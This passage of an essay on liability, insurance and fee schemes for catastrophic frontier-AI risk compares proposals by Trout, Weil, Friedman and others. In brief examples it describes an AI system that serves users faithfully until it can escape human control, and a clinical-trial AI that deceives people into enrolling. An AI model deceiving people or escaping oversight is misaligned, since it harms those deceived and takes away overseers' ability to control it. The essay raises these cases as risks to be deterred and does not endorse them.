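The inspections are more direct evidence. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the compulsory liability cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges more to insure plants they rate poorly. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with regulators' reports and with the safety index of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and share good practice. A company must belong to the institute to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer. The institute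 once got a utility's chief executive removed by passing its unheeded warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator.

The Three Mile Island accident happened while the plant had liability insurance. Trout concedes that skeptics "have a point", and suggests that mutuals may work better than insurers owned by investors. The nuclear record cannot settle this, because the mutual, the institute and tougher regulation all followed the same accident, so their effects are hard to separate. The mutual also does not sell the compulsory liability cover, the kind Trout wants AI developers to buy.

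A shared reputation can encourage companies to be secretive as well as safe. After the accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. They settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear companies, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Members of an AI mutual could have the same motive to keep an embarrassing investigation private.

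Studies of pollution offer better comparisons. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, examined a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. This is strong evidence that companies' inability to pay damages matters and that compulsory insurance can reduce it, but part of the improvement came from weaker companies producing less, and the equivalent in AI might be fewer developers.

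In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of data on leaks from underground fuel tanks. When one state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace tanks that were likely to leak. However, the study compares private insurance with a public fund, not with having no insurance. Insurers would also have far less information about a handful of AI developers than about fuel tanks, which are numerous and leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous.

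Insurers have also missed some risks entirely. Before September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised premiums steeply. Trout concludes that insurers price a catastrophe reasonably well once they know to look for it. To get them to look for AI disasters, Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government require insurers to price hypothetical ones, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

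### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they recall that the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security.

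Cyber insurers had poor data, because companies did not report many attacks and hackers kept changing their methods. They relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it used it properly. Most ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, which changes even faster and is harder to assess. They also think that insurers will exclude or limit catastrophic AI risks, since a fault in one widely used model could hit many policyholders at once. They would rather have governments require testing, audits and incident reports.

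Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan policyholders' systems continuously and to require protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' nervousness with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it, but say insurers struggle to check whether companies have set it up properly. Evidence that scanned companies suffer fewer breaches would help settle the matter, but Trout does not provide any.

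Trout's other reply is that crude premiums can still discourage excessive activity, because a developer that pays more as it deploys more models has a reason to slow down. That is true, but crude premiums don't reward care. If the developer in the example had $20 billion of insurance priced only on its size, taking the $200 million precaution would not lower its premium. Compulsory insurance could then leave it less careful than before, unless the insurer made the precaution a condition of cover.

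Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, even after major attacks. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premium income. But Trout acknowledges that they achieved this partly by limiting or excluding coverage of catastrophes, which an AI mandate would force them to cover. On the evidence so far, Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about ordinary competing insurers is stronger than Trout's. Their cyber example is weaker evidence about the single specialist insurer Trout wants, which would have large policies and access to developers' systems.

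Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many victims already have health or other insurance, so expanding companies' liability means paying twice for some of the same cover. He argues that consumers eventually bear this cost through higher prices, and could lose out even if strict liability made products safer. The objection is weaker for Trout's regime, because bystanders do not buy the developer's products and ordinary policies often exclude catastrophes.

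### The market in late 2026

In January 2026, Trout reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. The shortage was still a concern in September, when Allen proposed four policy measures to help a market for AI insurance develop (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026).

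Start-ups were trying to fill the gap. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) profiles a co-founder of one of them, Harbor. Trout's employer, AIUC, has raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m*, a blog post by Neely (2026), an adviser on technology and AI governance. Neely describes insurance against failures such as data leaks and hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact). This may help businesses trust AI products, but it falls far short of $2 billion of cover for a catastrophe.

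A mutual insurer for frontier developers was still only a proposal. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, with Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) argues that it would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, according to the author notes to an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). Trout thinks developers could start a mutual without a mandate if the government signaled its approval, since federal law already exempts insurers from much antitrust regulation. But each developer would have to open its systems to an insurer run by its competitors, and the developers that most underestimate the danger would have the least reason to join.

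## Harms too large for anyone to compensate

A disaster costing $10 trillion would far exceed the roughly $20 billion that private insurance can cover, and most governments could not make up the difference. After human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue or pay. Trout calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

Ordinary liability might still help indirectly. In the 2025 article, Trout argues that if survivable catastrophes are correlated with extinction, work to prevent them should also make extinction less likely. A developer that tightens its security to avoid a $5 billion cyberattack, for instance, also makes it harder for a model to escape. But some dangers may produce no smaller accidents first. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil describes an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control.

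### The AI Disaster Insurance Program

In the 2024 companion paper, Trout proposes charging developers for the risk before anything goes wrong. Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program, a developer would pay the government an indemnity fee for each training run above a threshold of effective compute. In return, the government would cover losses that private insurers will not cover.

A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, would first assign a cost to each kind of disaster. Respondents to a regular survey, perhaps yearly, would then estimate how likely each disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Most would be independent experts, but developers would also have to take part if they wanted to train a frontier model before the next survey. If the respondents put the chance of a $10 trillion loss at 0.1 percent, the fee would be $10 billion.

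Developers would pay the fee while still solvent, so bankruptcy would not limit what they had at stake. If a precaution halved the risk and the fee fell in proportion, the developer would save $5 billion.

The premiums that developers would pay the government are a form of insurance against a disaster that the government could survive and pay for. For extinction, they are a tax, since the government could not pay anyone. Trout grants this, calling the premiums "effectively a Pigouvian tax", a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others.

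Setting that tax requires a price for extinction, and nobody has agreed on one. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction would then mean a tax of $80 trillion, which is more than twice the yearly output of the United States and would amount to a ban. At a one-in-a-million chance, the tax would be $80 billion. Counting future generations could raise either figure almost without limit. The agency's choice of price could therefore determine whether anyone trained frontier models, however good the survey was.

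### Paying experts to be honest

Nobody can reward experts for correctly predicting extinction, and even survivable catastrophes are too rare to show whether an estimate such as 0.1 percent was accurate. Trout therefore turns to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each possible answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

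In a form equivalent to the one that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give, the score of someone who chose answer a is:

score = log(fₐ / gₐ) + α Σₖ fₖ log(pₖ / fₖ)

Here fₖ is the share of respondents who chose answer k, gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pₖ is the respondent's own prediction. The number α sets the weight given to accurate predictions. The first term is positive if the respondent's answer was more common than predicted. The second is zero if the respondent's prediction was exactly right and negative otherwise.

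Suppose everyone predicts that 20 percent of respondents will put a risk above 0.1 percent, but 30 percent do. With natural logarithms and α set to 1, those who answered "above" score 0.38 and those who answered "below" score −0.16.

The method works because people use their own opinions to estimate what others think. Someone who privately considers the risk high will expect more people to share that view than someone who considers it low would. Respondents therefore expect their true opinion to be more common than the whole group predicts, so they do best by reporting it.

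This result depends on four assumptions, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Before receiving their private information, respondents must share the same beliefs, and those beliefs must be the same about every respondent. Their private information must be independent once the underlying facts are fixed, and the group must be large. The method also works only for questions with categorical answers, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), so the survey would have to offer ranges of probability as answers.

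AI experts do not fit these assumptions well. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. This gap may reflect different starting beliefs rather than different private information. Experts also read the same papers and talk to one another. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would reveal what they sincerely believed, including any mistake that most of them shared.

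### Why developers might still lie

Developers would gain from understating the risk. Trout does not specify how the agency would combine the answers, but if it averaged those of 100 respondents, a developer that answered zero instead of 0.1 percent would cut its own $10 billion fee by $100 million. Trout suggests scaling up the survey payments until developers would make more money by answering honestly. But if the agency scaled everyone's payments equally, university researchers would also stand to gain or lose around $100 million depending on their answers.

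Trout's alternative is to calculate each developer's fee without using its own answer. Each developer could then affect only its competitors' fees, and would gain by exaggerating the risk to raise them. Trout welcomes this rivalry because it would discourage developers from agreeing to give low answers, but they would still have a reason to answer dishonestly.

Honesty is also an equilibrium only if respondents expect a large enough majority of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore want the vast majority to be experts with no conflicts of interest. Such experts may be hard to find, since many people who understand frontier models work for developers or are funded by them. Safety researchers could have the opposite bias, because Trout would spend some of the fees on their field.

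Respondents could also coordinate their answers. If everyone agreed to say "above" when they meant "below", and vice versa, they would score the same as if they had all been honest. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and forbid participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand. Published surveys would still give respondents a good idea of what others were likely to say, and Trout accepts that the method becomes unreliable when predictions are based on a recent survey.

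### Does a fee based on compute reward care?

Trout criticizes the indemnity fees that nuclear operators once paid under the Price-Anderson Act. The government calculated each fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed figure, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. A fee based on compute discourages large training runs but has a similar weakness, because two developers using the same compute could pay the same fee even if one was much more careful.

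The yearly survey is an improvement, because fees would fall if experts thought the whole industry had become safer. But Trout's sample question is about "an AI trained on compute x", not a particular developer's AI. Suppose five developers each pay $10 billion, and one of them halves its own risk. The industry's average risk falls from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, and everyone's fee falls by $1 billion. The careful developer has reduced expected harm by $5 billion but saves only $1 billion, so it would not take a precaution that cost $2 billion.

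The survey could ask about each developer separately, and Trout mentions an "individualized" fee. Outside experts would then have to judge precautions they could not see. The developer would know most about them, but Trout's second remedy for lying would exclude its answer from the calculation of its own fee. Inspections could give the experts this information, though Trout chose a survey partly to avoid relying on inspections. The fee also applies to training, so it would give developers little reason to add safeguards when they later released the model.

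### Matching funds for safety research

The fee would do more to encourage research that made every developer safer. In the example, a discovery that halved the industry's risk would save each developer $5 billion. But each would still prefer the others to pay for the research. Weil agrees that liability cannot solve this problem and, in *The limits of liability* (2024), suggests prizes and public subsidies.

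Trout would use some of the fee revenue to match developers' contributions through quadratic financing, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions: F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)². The same $4 million from developers can therefore receive very different amounts of public matching money, depending on how the contributions are divided among them.

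| Contributions from developers | Government adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|
| One gives $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Two give $2 million each | $4 million | $8 million |
| Four give $1 million each | $12 million | $16 million |

When four developers contribute equally, one more dollar from any of them adds about $4 to the project once it is matched. Each will keep giving until an extra dollar of funding is worth only 25 cents to it. At that point the extra dollar is worth $1 to the four together, which is the efficient place to stop. Without matching, each would stop when an extra dollar was worth $1 to itself, even though it would still be worth $4 to the group. This calculation counts only the contributors' benefits, so it includes the public's safety only as far as the fees reflect it.

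Buterin and colleagues describe collusion and fraud as the method's central vulnerabilities. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $1 million on their own project. If each splits the money equally between both projects, each project receives $2 million instead of $1 million. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that this reciprocal backing can be part of an equilibrium when funding rounds continue indefinitely.

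Buterin and colleagues reply that cartel members would be tempted to cheat one another. In their example, 100 people each put in $1,000 and share the proceeds, and anyone who secretly keeps the $1,000 ends up $801 better off. But the sponsor in that example pays only a tenth of the full quadratic amount. If five developers each put $1 million into a sham project with full matching, each would get back $5 million, a profit of $4 million. A developer that kept its $1 million would profit by only $3.2 million, so it would do better to contribute.

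A smaller match reduces the reward for collusion but also reduces funding for honest research. At one-fifth of full matching, the four developers' $4 million would produce $6.4 million instead of $16 million. Audits would be a better defense and should be practical with so few contributors. Trout, however, expects the projects to need "minimal vetting", which seems too optimistic.

### Punitive damages for near misses

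Weil would instead make developers pay for uninsurable risks when their systems cause smaller, related harms. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. Its behavior shows that it will deceive people in ways its developer did not intend, and a more capable system with the same fault might have caused a catastrophe. Weil would have the court award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, for the catastrophe the developer risked.

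In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the total expected harm that nobody could compensate. Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all the compensable harms. Suppose N is $10 billion, as in the fee example, and Cₜ is $100 million. A victim who lost $1 million would receive $100 million in punitive damages if Eₚ equaled Eₐ.

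A developer that tried to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely would not lower its total punitive damages under the formula unless it prevented every compensable accident. Weil's approach also targets individual developers better than a fee based on compute, since a developer pays more if its own system reveals a dangerous fault.

Trout raises four objections to punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened. They would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without all the available information. The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might invest in good lawyers instead of safety.

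Weil does not appear to have answered Trout directly but has addressed some of these points. To help courts estimate the risk, Weil proposes testing whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum figure. The tests would make courts' estimates less arbitrary, but they could also inform Trout's survey, so they do not favor either scheme.

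Weil largely concedes the objection about the shortage of smaller harms. If there were 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, or $20 trillion using Trout's limit of $20 billion. With only ten warning shots, they could deal with harms up to $200 billion. In an online comment, Weil doubts that any politically viable policy would do much about catastrophes that come without warning. Trout's fee would at least apply to them. Weil has not abandoned punitive damages, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would present them as part of a wider liability framework.

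### Sharing losses with competitors and investors

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. If a developer with $10 billion caused $100 billion in damage, its competitors would owe the other $90 billion. Each competitor's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

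Friedman recognizes that a developer might take more risks if its competitors covered part of the loss. The simplest safeguard is to make competitors pay only after the responsible developer has paid all it can. Friedman adds that any remaining temptation to be reckless would give competitors more reason to monitor one another.

Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough. The levy that Congress added to the nuclear law in 1975 works in much the same way, but reactor owners did not set up an effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. This is weak evidence, because the accident happened only four years after Congress added the levy. A more basic problem is that Friedman's suggested formula, like Trout's fee, measures a developer's size better than its care. Shared liability also can't deter extinction, because the competitors would not survive to pay.

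Reti and Weil propose raising money from investors in advance through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains, investors would place money in a separate legal entity and receive yearly payments from the developer. If a defined AI disaster occurred, some or all of their money would help pay for the damage, even if the developer went bankrupt.

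Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would want 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million annually, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, perhaps growing to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. An independent safety index would set part of each developer's payment, so the scheme rewards individual care. But a developer paying $10 million a year can't save more than that each year by being careful.

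What triggers a payout also affects developers' incentives. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying once industry-wide losses passed a threshold would avoid disputes over who was responsible but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

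### Would a government backstop subsidize risk?

A government promise to cover catastrophic losses could encourage developers to take more risks. Trout replies that the government already bears these losses implicitly, because it cannot credibly refuse to help victims or to rescue a critical industry. Developers now get that protection for free, which creates a moral hazard sometimes called "charity hazard". The government could instead charge them a fee for it.

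This reply works only if the fee reflects the risk, and Trout's own examples show that governments often fail at this. The federal flood insurance program has struggled to set its prices. The terrorism program charges essentially flat rates after the event, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programs abroad have. In the 2025 article, Trout argues that the worst moral hazard comes from national compensation funds such as the one for oil spills, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. A fee per unit of compute would have nearly the same problem if a developer's own precautions barely changed what it paid.

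The government's existing exposure to the costs of an AI disaster is also uncertain. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the responsible companies received little lasting charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services. Trout accepts that an AI disaster might lead to harsh regulation instead of a bailout. If developers currently expect no bailout, an explicit promise of one could make them less careful.

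Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. Tran also argues that a catastrophic AI harm could exceed any single country's capacity to respond. Trout does not say whether the American program would compensate foreign victims, who might suffer most of the damage.

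The fees also might not be available to pay victims. Trout recommends spending them on safety research and other public programs, so taxpayers would have to pay after a disaster. Congress could instead collect the fee without promising to cover any losses. Developers would have the same reason to lower their fees and no new guarantee to rely on, but victims would depend on whatever relief Congress later approved.
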